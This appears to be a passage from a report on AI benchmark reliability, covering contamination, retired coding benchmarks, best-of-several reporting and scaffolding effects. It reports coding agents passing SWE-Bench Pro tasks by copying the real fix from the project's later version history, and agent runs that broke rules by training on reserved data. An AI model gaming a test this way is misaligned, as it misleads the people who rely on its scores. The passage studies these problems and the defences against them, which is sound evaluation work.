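**Exposure labels** record each entrant's preparation for the test. They are easy to produce and work even for models that outsiders can't train. Xiao (2026) proposes them in *ClawProBench*, a benchmark for agents, along with a fixed set of 68 tasks and records of retired ones. Xiao notes that developers can also fit an agent to public tasks through its prompts, choice of tools or retry rules, so a label should cover the scaffold as well as the model. A label can be as simple as the disclosure that OpenAI's o3 had trained on practice puzzles for ARC-AGI, François Chollet's reasoning test.

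Labels do not correct a score, and they depend on developers being honest and keeping good records. A company that chose its training text by comparing benchmark scores might not think of this as preparation. Still, every published result should have a label, because without one readers can't tell whether they need either of the remedies that take more work.

A label for the trained version of Kimi K2.7 Code could state that it was trained on 1,700 tasks in the styles of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, that its developers found no overlap between those tasks and the six tests, and that four of the tests used a scaffold much like the one in training. Readers comparing it with a model that lacked this training would then know that training the other model on the same tasks might narrow the gap in scores.

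## Test answers seen in training or found during the test

When a test is contaminated, the model remembers or looks up answers that other people worked out, so its score includes their work. A model that has only practiced on similar problems still has to solve the ones in the test.

### Degrees of contamination

One problem in GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. If the training data contain both the question and its answer, a model may reply "624" without doing any arithmetic. The model can then get a question right that it would otherwise be certain to get wrong, but only if it remembers that question.

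If the training data contain only the question, the model has no answer to recall. A developer could still have a stronger model solve the problem and then train the tested model on the solution. Practice on unanswered questions can also raise a score, as in Wang and Heckel's experiments, but most of that gain probably comes from familiarity with the type of problem.

A paraphrase might replace James with Maria as the person posting the letters, which changes the wording of the test question but not the steps or the answer. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) imitated this kind of contamination by having a language model reword all 1,319 GSM8K test questions without changing the numbers, then training models on the reworded versions.

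Published discussion of a problem may give only part of the answer. For example, software release notes might name a new setting without showing the code behind it. This helps less if the missing detail was the hard part.

A model with tools may also find answers during the test, on the web or in the files that come with the task. Searching the training data can't detect this, because the answer may not be there. This favors models that search thoroughly.

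How much contamination helps a model also depends on the type of test. According to *DCR* (2025), which studied models with different levels of contamination, an arithmetic problem requires the exact solution, unlike a classification test. A vague memory might be enough to pick the right category, but it won't produce an exact answer such as 624.

### How testers look for contamination

The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test, say 13 in a row. Developers commonly delete matching passages before training. But the search misses paraphrases and translations, and it can flag harmless text, such as a famous speech quoted in a question.

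Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of a programming contest's older problems but only 35 percent of those published after its cutoff. It may have memorized the older ones, or the contest may have become harder. If a model with a much earlier cutoff shows no drop at the same date, the contest probably did not become harder. Even then, the published cutoff may not cover material that the developer added in post-training, and new contest problems sometimes repeat old ones.

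Another check uses the order of a benchmark's questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the text in its published order, then does the same for 999 random orders. If the model hasn't seen the file, the published order has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. A first-place ranking is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on the file, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained. A developer can also defeat the check by shuffling the questions before training, and many companies don't let outsiders see the probabilities.

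Testers can also rewrite the questions and see whether the score falls. *MathConstruct* (2025) used GPT-4o to rephrase its math problems and tested 12 models on both versions. Only OpenAI's o1-mini did noticeably worse on the new wording, by 4.0 points with a margin of error of 3.6. But if each of 12 clean models has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 46 percent. The drop was not significant after correcting for this. A rewritten test can also miss contamination, because a model that learned a problem's solution may be able to apply it to the reworded question.

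*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a more drastic rewrite of GSM8K that kept the wording and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operators, so that its solutions could not have been in any training data. The researchers applied CoDeC, which measures whether seeing other examples from a test helps a model predict the next one. Examples usually help a model predict new text but can make it worse at predicting text it has memorized. Depending on the model, this sign of memorization appeared in 21 to 78 percent of the sampled GSM8K problems and in none of the redefined ones. The researchers call memorization the only remaining explanation. It is a likely one, but the examples would also help more on the redefined problems because they show how the unfamiliar operators work.

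### GSM1k

To test for contamination, the data company Scale AI had people write a new version of GSM8K from scratch (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and invented others that needed the same number of steps, without using language models. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks for errors. The researchers then discarded some of these so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

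The researchers checked in three ways whether the new test was as hard as GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 from GSM8K. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed also scored about the same on both tests.

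Some later models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse, while the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. The affected models could still do much of the math. Phi-2, for example, fell by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. But the relationship was loose. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops without assigning the text especially high probability, while the Llemma models did assign it high probability and had almost no drop. Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, so a small amount of contamination doesn't necessarily raise a score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may instead have trained on similar problems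 or used GSM8K scores to choose between versions of a model.

Later researchers have been cautious about the result. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a gap could also arise if the new problems are harder in some unmeasured way, and proposes checking whether a program can use superficial features to tell the two sets apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the study raises a reasonable concern about exposure but doesn't separate contamination from every other explanation. The test has still been useful for spotting suspicious scores. When general chat models beat specialized reasoning models on GSM8K, *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested the chat models on GSM1k and found drops of 2 to 7 percent.

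### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of new model announcements. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from the original SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in Python projects. The model does not see the tests used to judge its fixes. Some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500.

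In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and memorized answers as the reasons.

Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4 percent). One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description did not name. Another task's description covered one bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three. These 82 tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent.

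GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes, that the setting was added around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of every task. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to prompt each model, and another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced details of the problem and its fix, including line numbers. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

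OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorization had added, and reciting a fix on request differs from using it while working on a bug. But faulty tests make memory more useful. If a test required a name the task never mentioned, an engineer new to the project would probably fail it, while a model that remembered the original fix could pass. As scores rose, more of the remaining gains were therefore likely to come from memory. The research organization Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

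OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI whose public tasks cover several programming languages. OpenAI found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, top models solved around 23 percent of its tasks, compared with more than 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

In July 2026, less than five months after making the recommendation, OpenAI withdrew it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed some broken tasks, equal to at least a tenth of the benchmark. It could have done so without having seen the answers, because some of the faulty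 tests accepted incomplete fixes.

OpenAI did not name a replacement for SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied answers during that test, so the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced it in its coding index with DeepSWE, a test by the startup Datacurve.

### Fixes found during the test

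Testers create a task from an old bug by restoring a copy of the project to just before the fix. In SWE-Bench Pro, however, each copy's change history still included later changes, including the fix, so an agent could search the history and copy the answer.

In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported Datacurve's review of about 90 runs per model. Copied fixes accounted for about 18 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25 percent of Opus 4.6's. The review found no copied fixes from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Datacurve had a competing benchmark to promote, but other researchers have confirmed the problem.

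*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured the effect by removing the later history and running the test again. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of the models solved:

| Model | With later history | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6 | 57.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8 | 43.4 | −14.4 |
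| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 | −6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6 | 53.7 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 54.5 | +0.5 |

The rankings also changed, with Opus 4.6 falling from third to eighth among the 13 proprietary models in the study. GPT-5.4 opened the exact fix and then passed in 5.3 percent of all tasks, although Datacurve had not caught it doing so. Datacurve's 90 runs covered only 30 tasks, so chance may explain part of the disagreement. Differences in prompts and tools may also explain part of it.

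Prompting another model, Qwen3.6 27B, to consult the history before editing raised its score from 51.4 to 66.8 percent. Without the later history, it scored 49.7 percent.

SWE-bench-Multilingual had a similar fault. The software that prepared its tasks removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that after the researchers fixed this, none of eight models scored higher and Opus 4.7 lost 8 points.

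Programmers consult a project's history, so an agent that does the same is not necessarily trying to cheat. But a programmer working on a new bug can't find the fix there, because nobody has written it yet. If an agent finds the fix in the history, its score includes the work of the person who wrote it, whatever the agent intended.

Testers block access to the answers in several ways. Epoch AI cuts off network access and removes the project's history after the date of the original bug report, but leaves the earlier history that a programmer would have had. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, hides the whole history and blocks the main website that hosts the projects. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that more powerful models may still find other ways around. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that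 closing one route is not enough, because a web search and the project's history can both lead to the same fix.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web retrieval and commands that inspect the version history. Where it can't block those commands, it searches the record of each run afterwards and counts a success as a failure if the agent used one. This rule is simple to apply, but it also penalizes an agent that looked only at earlier changes and solved the problem itself.

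### Keeping answers away from models

Benchmark authors can put a marker string, a unique piece of random text, in every copy of a test so that developers can find and delete those files before training. If a model can recite the string, at least one file containing it was in the training data. Marker strings take almost no effort to add, but they depend on developers' cooperation and can't flag a forum post that discusses a question without including the string. OpenAI recommends using them and putting published tests behind passwords.

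Newly written questions don't depend on anyone's cooperation at first. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects, so there was no earlier fix for a model to find. This advantage ends when the questions are published, and writing more is expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the cost rises as models improve, because fewer experts can write questions hard enough to tell the best models apart.

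A program can easily generate new versions of a question by changing its numbers, much as TPC-DS fills in its queries after the database has loaded. Zhang and colleagues object that these versions cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has learned to solve the problem about James can solve it for any number of friends.

Keeping test questions private keeps them useful for longer. SWE-Bench Pro has a private set of tasks from startups' own code, which should not be in public training data. But to test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there. Scale AI had to do this with GSM1k. It believed companies did not usually train on such data, but it held back a few finished problems in case they did. If a model later did much better on the problems it had received than on those held back, that would be evidence of a leak.

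In delayed release, developers keep a test private but commit to publishing it later. Scale AI promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three open models built on different base models reached 95 percent. Delayed release protects the test while it is in use and later lets outsiders check old results. Setting the release terms in advance also makes it harder for developers to keep postponing an embarrassing inspection.

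### Who could see FrontierMath

A company can have access to a private test that is used to rank it. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, in November 2024, it did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for them.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it received only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the arrangement.

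As criticism grew, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about its partnership with OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI employees had publicly described the test as "strongly held out".

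None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by seeing which branches of mathematics the problems cover and writing practice material to match. OpenAI's competitors did not have that opportunity, so a reader comparing their scores had to trust that OpenAI had not used it.

Epoch AI's safeguard was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This is better than a promise, though OpenAI's staff could in principle solve the problems themselves. The set is also small. If a model's true score were 25 percent on both the 50 problems and the other 250, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points, so a smaller unfair advantage might go unnoticed.

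### The cost of secrecy

OpenAI found that nearly a third of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, which it could not have done if the benchmark had been entirely private. Outsiders would have seen only the scores and could not have told a model's failure from a faulty test. Outside checks are needed even after careful preparation like that of SWE-bench Verified, where three engineers reviewed every task before release.

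Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a test's questions makes its scores less reliable over time, while publishing its procedures makes them more reliable. They recommend keeping the current questions private under independent governance and being open about the rest. For FrontierMath, that would have meant stating from the start who paid for the problems and who could read them, which would not have revealed any answers.

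Even when a benchmark's procedures are public, readers can't find errors in its hidden tests. The Decoder reports that in one SWE-Bench Pro task, a hidden test requires two spaces where the instructions ask for one. An independent reviewer has to read the questions while they are in use. The benchmark's developers can then publish each set of questions when they retire it, so that others can check for errors the reviewer missed.

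## Tuning, repeated attempts and reporting the best result

A developer can raise a model's score by running a test several times and publishing the best result, even if the model has never seen the questions. This works well with language models because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next.

### What luck adds to the best of several runs

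Suppose a coding model's true score, its average over a very large number of runs, is 60 percent, and single runs vary around that with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two runs will differ by about 1.7 points on average, so the better of the two will be about 0.8 points above the true score. Further runs raise the expected best score, though by less and less:

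| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the true score | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 60.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 61.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 62.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 63.8% |

A developer who publishes the best of ten runs raises the reported score by about 2.3 points without improving the model, so customers will still get a model that scores 60 percent.

Noise of 1.5 points is realistic. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, at two randomness settings. The standard deviations were above 1.5 points even with randomness set to zero. An agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of the ten runs one looked at.

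The attempts often differ, in which case part of the gain is real. Suppose the developer tries ten prompts whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and runs each prompt once with the same noise as before. The best result will be about 2.8 points above the average, but only about 0.9 points will come from a better prompt and the other 1.9 from luck. To find out how good the chosen prompt is, the developer has to run it again and publish the second score. New questions are better for this because the prompt may happen to suit the old ones.

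The FAQ for an OpenAI contest in training small language models, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, lets entrants tune their training settings over a series of runs. But they may not try thousands of random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run, and submit the luckiest. Good settings should also help in later training runs, but a lucky seed probably won't. The FAQ acknowledges that there is "no perfectly clean line".

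### Practice and the TPC-A record

Vendors also get better at running a test with practice, which contributed to the rise in the best TPC-A result from 33 to 3,692 transactions per second. Shanley says vendors usually run the first test for bragging rights, on a system that is "grossly unoptimized" compared with later ones. This low starting point makes the later growth look larger.

Shanley does not estimate how much of the increase came from practice, but the prices help put it in proportion. The first system cost about $840,000, or $25,500 for each transaction per second. The record holder cost about $18 million, or $4,873 for each transaction per second. It was 111 times as fast but about 21 times as expensive, so speed per dollar rose only about fivefold. That gain includes the effects of cheaper hardware and better software as well as more skillful testing.

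A well-tuned result, unlike a lucky run, can be repeated, but a customer needs the same tuning skill to repeat it. The DebitCredit paper had already reported that customers reached only a small fraction of the advertised speeds.

### SPEC's base and peak scores

SPEC uses two kinds of score to separate ordinary tuning from intensive tuning. For a base score, the tester must use the same compiler and settings for every program in a suite written in the same language, apart from approved exceptions that a program needs to run. For a peak score, the tester may choose different settings for each program. Peak scores are optional, but anyone who publishes one on SPEC's website must publish the base score too. According to SPEC, the base score represents a user who wants good performance but would rather not spend time tuning individual programs. The difference between the two scores shows how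 much the additional tuning improved performance.

Testers can still spend months looking for the best base settings, since SPEC doesn't limit how many they try. But the same settings have to suit up to 14 programs, which makes it harder to exploit the peculiarities of any one program.

SPEC also restricts profile-based tuning to peak scores. In this kind of tuning, the tester compiles a program, runs it on sample data and records which parts of the code it uses most. The compiler then uses this record, called a profile, to build a faster version. For example, if a program checks payments for fraud and almost never finds any, the compiler can arrange the instructions so that the no-fraud path runs fastest. The tester must create the profile with separate training data that SPEC supplies, not the data from the timed run. The profiling runs do not count toward the score.

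The TPC-DS rules allow profile-based tuning without requiring a second, untuned score. Database vendors may use it freely when they build the product they sell. A tester who uses it to tune the product for the benchmark must disclose the procedure, and the vendor must support the resulting software. The procedure must also be one that a customer could reasonably carry out on the product as shipped. These rules protect buyers from results they couldn't reproduce, but unlike SPEC's base score, they don't show buyers what performance to expect without the tuning.

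SPEC requires testers to run each program two or three times to limit the effect of luck. Its software uses the median of three runs or the slower of two. If the noise is normally distributed, the slower of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations slower than the mean, so a tester who skips the third run should expect a slightly worse result. All the runs behind a published result must come from one continuous session, so that testers can't combine their best times from many sessions. A tester could still repeat the whole session and publish the best one, but SPEC expects others to be able to reproduce the result within a small range.

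Repeated runs create another problem if a system learns from them. Some processors and software adapt to a program while it runs, so the second run could be faster than the first. SPEC allows this adaptation within a run but forbids a system from keeping information about a specific program between runs. In the extreme case SPEC describes, a system could recognize the program and its inputs and simply print the answer. Evaluations of AI agents that keep notes between attempts need a similar rule, because an agent's fifth attempt would benefit from the work of the first four.

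### How MLPerf limits tuning

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, a group of benchmarks for AI hardware and software. Like SPEC, MLPerf separates results by how much the tester may change. *MLPerf Inference*, the results page for tests of trained models, describes two divisions. In the closed division, everyone must use the same model as the reference version, so that the results compare hardware or software. In the open division, testers may retrain the model or use a different one. A company that makes its system faster by substituting a smaller model would have to enter the open division. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results from the two divisions to point out the differences.

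Some methods are unacceptable because they depend on the test itself. MLPerf's *inference rules* of April 2019 banned systems from detecting a benchmark and behaving differently for it, as SPEC bans benchmark specials. They also banned implementations that encoded information about the content of the input data. Without the second ban, a tester could store the right labels for a known set of photographs and look them up during the test.

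MLPerf also uses random seeds to generate the requests a system must handle. Under MLPerf's May 2024 submission rules, testers receive these seeds a week before the deadline. This prevents them from tuning for the exact sequence of requests months in advance, but it is less strict than TPC-DS, where the seed does not exist until the system has finished preparing.

Training benchmarks need more protection from luck. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality, and some runs get there sooner by chance, for example because of the order of the training examples. MLPerf (2020) therefore requires several runs, drops the lowest and highest results and averages the rest. Testers must submit the logs from every run. Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction* lists the minimum for version 3.0 as three runs for a large language model, five for image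 classification and 40 for a medical imaging task. If testers could publish only the fastest of five runs, their result would be 1.16 standard deviations better on average. Dropping both extremes removes this advantage.

MLPerf also limits which hyperparameters testers may change and what values they may use. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training begins, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. During the review after submission, testers may adopt settings from one another's entries if they declare it. These rules reduce the advantage of companies that can afford thousands of trial runs.

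### AlgoPerf's tuning budget

The search for settings is part of the contest in AlgoPerf, a benchmark from MLCommons. It compares how fast training algorithms, the methods that adjust a model's weights, reach a target quality on the same models and hardware. *AlgoPerf* describes two sets of rules, one for users who can try several settings at once and one for users with a single machine.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition. Under the external tuning rules, each entrant submitted a range of settings. The organizers drew five combinations from it, trained a model with each and counted only the fastest time. They did this five times and used the median of the five resulting times.

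External tuning gives every entrant five attempts and uses the best one. The repetitions show what a user with five attempts can typically expect. On ResNet-50, an image recognition model, only one entry reached the target reliably. Three others, including the eventual winner, reached it in at least one of the five repetitions but failed in most, so they received no credit for that model.

Under the self-tuning rules, the organizers also used the median of five repetitions, but each repetition was a single run. An algorithm could try different settings during that run, but the time this took counted toward its result. The winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, was the only self-tuning entry to beat the organizers' baseline, training models about 8 percent faster on average.

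The winner under external tuning was about 24 percent faster than Schedule-Free AdamW, the self-tuning winner, on the seven models that both trained successfully. That comparison doesn't count the extra machines used for external tuning. If the self-tuning winner needs 100 hours on one machine, the external winner needs roughly 80 hours on each of five machines, or 400 machine-hours in total. The external winner is the better choice for someone who has four spare machines and wants to finish sooner, but not for someone who pays by the machine-hour.

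An updated competition showed how much careful tuning can achieve without a new algorithm. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 self-tuning entries on nine models, with one group of settings for all nine. A new version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first. The runner-up was nominally a newer algorithm, AdEMAMix, but its settings made it practically the same as AdamW, a standard method from the 2010s. The researchers describe it as "just a very well-tuned AdamW submission", and it finished ahead of several more recent methods, including Muon. A comparison between a carefully tuned new method and an untuned AdamW could easily have put the new method ahead.

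AlgoPerf does not count the time entrants spend looking for settings that suit all of the main test models. Entrants know these models in advance and can search for as long as they like. In the first competition, the organizers tried to limit the benefit of this search by also testing each algorithm on altered versions of some models. An algorithm that failed on an altered version lost its credit for the original.

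### Private versions in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, gave some developers more attempts than others. Visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the site converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings differed only by luck, the highest rating would be about two standard deviations too high.

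A company also learns from private testing what visitors ask and which answers they like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2 percent of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which develops competing models.

The site's operators replied that they had published their policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024. They said that a company could choose to submit more versions than others without this being unfair, and that new votes after a model's release would soon correct any rating inflated by luck.

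The last point answers the problem of luck well, provided that the site keeps collecting votes on the same version. It doesn't deal with the information that companies gain, or with a version that wins because it suits the visitors' tastes especially well. Such a version would keep its high rating however many people voted, even if it were no better at other work. Publishing the number of private versions would at least have let readers judge how much selection went into a rating.

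### How much coding agents vary

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents do the same task repeatedly to find out how much a single run can mislead. Each agent received a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had to improve it. The researchers then tested the result on a million flights the agent had not seen, measuring how often the program rated a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time flight. The original program did this 71.5 percent of the time.

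In the main study, the researchers combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Almost every run improved the program, but the amount varied widely. The pairings' average results, excluding runs that broke the rules, were all within 0.95 points of one another, while the runs of a single pairing typically had a standard deviation of 1.07 points. When the researchers compared two pairings that used the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker pairing appeared better 28 to 44 percent of the time.

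A common approximation gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference between two systems:

**Runs of each system = 16 × (s/d)²**

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference. With this many runs, an evaluator has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If s is 1.5 points, an evaluator needs 9 runs of each system to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. In the flight study, telling two scaffolds apart on the same model would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

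Getting a better program took far fewer runs. Choosing the best of three attempts raised the typical result from 74.1 to 74.9 percent, and choosing the best of ten raised it to 75.5. The gain was real because the researchers chose each program on one set of flights and measured it on another. A team that does the same can keep the program it chose. If a developer instead publishes the best of ten benchmark runs, its customers shouldn't expect the same score, because luck helped produce it.

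Even so, some of the improvement was specific to flights from 2006. The agents had checked their work on flights from that year, and the million test flights were from the same year. On flights from 2007, choosing the best of three attempts gained 0.2 points instead of 0.8.

Choosing the highest score also tended to select runs that had broken the rules. Ten of the 312 runs had trained on data reserved for checking the program or had used information from the whole batch of flights to predict each one. These ten included the seven highest-scoring runs in the study. Excluding all ten lowered the best result from 82.9 to 77.0 percent. Evaluators should therefore check every attempt for violations before picking the best one.

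### One success in several attempts

Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. A stricter measure, pass^k, requires all k attempts to succeed. Two invented systems show how far apart these can be. System A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. System B has a 50 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt:

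| Share of tasks solved | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| On the first attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least once in five attempts | 50% | 97% |
| In all five attempts | 50% | 3% |

For system B, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Single-attempt scores do not show the difference between the systems. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend publishing both pass@k and pass^k.

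The 97 percent is the right figure for a programmer who has reliable tests. The programmer can run system B up to five times, at up to five times the cost, and keep a version that passes. Someone who asks for legal advice usually can't check the answers this way. Five attempts would leave that person with conflicting answers and no way to choose between them, so the first-attempt score is more relevant. A benchmark that reports pass@k uses its own answer key to find the successful attempt, and most users don't have an answer key.

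The same system can look safe or dangerous depending on the measure. An attacker who can try to break into a network five times unnoticed needs only one success, so a safety tester should look at the 97 percent chance that at least one attempt works. A company that wants an agent to make five payments without an error should look at the 3 percent chance that all five succeed.

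## Scaffolding and the boundary of the system tested

A leaderboard usually lists a score under a model's name, but changing the scaffold the model works in or the computers it runs on can also change the score. Those computers may belong to a third company. Database vendors faced a similar problem in 1990, when they disagreed over whether a test of transaction processing should include terminals and a network.

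### The argument over TPC-A and TPC-B

TPC-A included both, with ten simulated terminals for every transaction per second. According to Shanley, everyone at the council considered this one of the test's main strengths, because it covered a whole system of a kind anyone could picture. TPC-B left both out, which suited companies that sold only servers or database software.

Opponents of TPC-B objected to its flattering rates and prices, and also worried that people would confuse it with TPC-A, since both tests reported transactions per second. The first TPC-A system, in July 1990, cost $25,500 for each transaction per second, and the first TPC-B system, about a year later, cost $4,167. A buyer who took these for the same measure would have concluded that prices had fallen by more than 80 percent in a year. Some of the drop came from leaving out the terminals and network, but the machines also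 differed, so nobody can tell how much.

The council never really settled whether a benchmark should include the network and the users. Vendors published about 300 TPC-A results and 130 TPC-B results, and users and analysts never accepted TPC-B as widely as TPC-A. Yet in January 1998 the council announced a web benchmark that again left out the network and the users. Database buyers could at least tell TPC-A and TPC-B results apart by their units, which Shanley gives as "tpsA" and "tpsB". AI results seldom have even a simple label like this to show where the boundary of the tested system lies.

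### One agent run, step by step

Suppose an agent has to fix a library's loan software, which gives the wrong due date when a loan runs past December 31. The model only takes in text and produces text, so the scaffold has to do everything else. (Nobody helps the agent in this example. If somebody did, that person would be part of the system too.)

The scaffold first combines the bug report, a list of tools and some standing instructions into the text the model will read. One instruction is to reproduce a bug before changing any code. The model follows it by writing a small test with a loan that starts on December 20. This good working habit came from the engineer who wrote the instruction, though a reader might credit it to the model.

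Next, the model outputs a request to search the code for "due date". The scaffold finds the request in the model's text, runs the search and returns the first 50 of 900 matching lines, sorted so that files named in the bug report come first. The model opens the right file immediately, partly because of this sorting.

The model's first edit contains a formatting mistake. This scaffold sends back an error message and lets the model try again. Another might end the run there, and the benchmark would record a failure.

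After 40 steps, the conversation has almost filled the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The scaffold shortens the older search results to make room. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested the effect of managing the context this way ("harness" is another word for scaffold), using a deliberately small window of 20,480 tokens. With the same weights, a model solved 43 of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified when the scaffold supplied the full conversation, and 72 when the scaffold shortened old results and intervened when the work stalled or repeated itself.

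The model then outputs a message that the bug is fixed. The scaffold runs the project's tests and sends the model the result of one that fails. The model's second fix passes. Without this check, the agent would have submitted the first fix.

The scaffold's limits also determine when a run ends and what happens to unfinished work. In *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), a 20-minute limit stopped 81 runs, but in 22 of them the agent had already produced a fix that passed. The original plan would have counted all 81 as failures. The grading software instead graded whatever fix existed when time ran out.

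Some scaffolds do much more of the task themselves. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three levels of scaffolding on a task where an agent collects records and sometimes meets a fault. At the first level, the scaffold handles every critical step, and the models perform equally well. At the second, the scaffold fetches the pages and writes the final file, so the model only has to choose whether to retry or skip after a fault. At the third, the model does everything, and performance differs widely between models. But a weak model can also fail at the third level because it can't copy out all the records, even if it handled the faults well.

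### Changing only the scaffold

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Older models could vary more. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6 percent in one scaffold to 53.6 percent in another. For the much newer Claude Opus 4.5, it gives 76.8 percent in a minimal scaffold and 77.6 percent in a more elaborate one.

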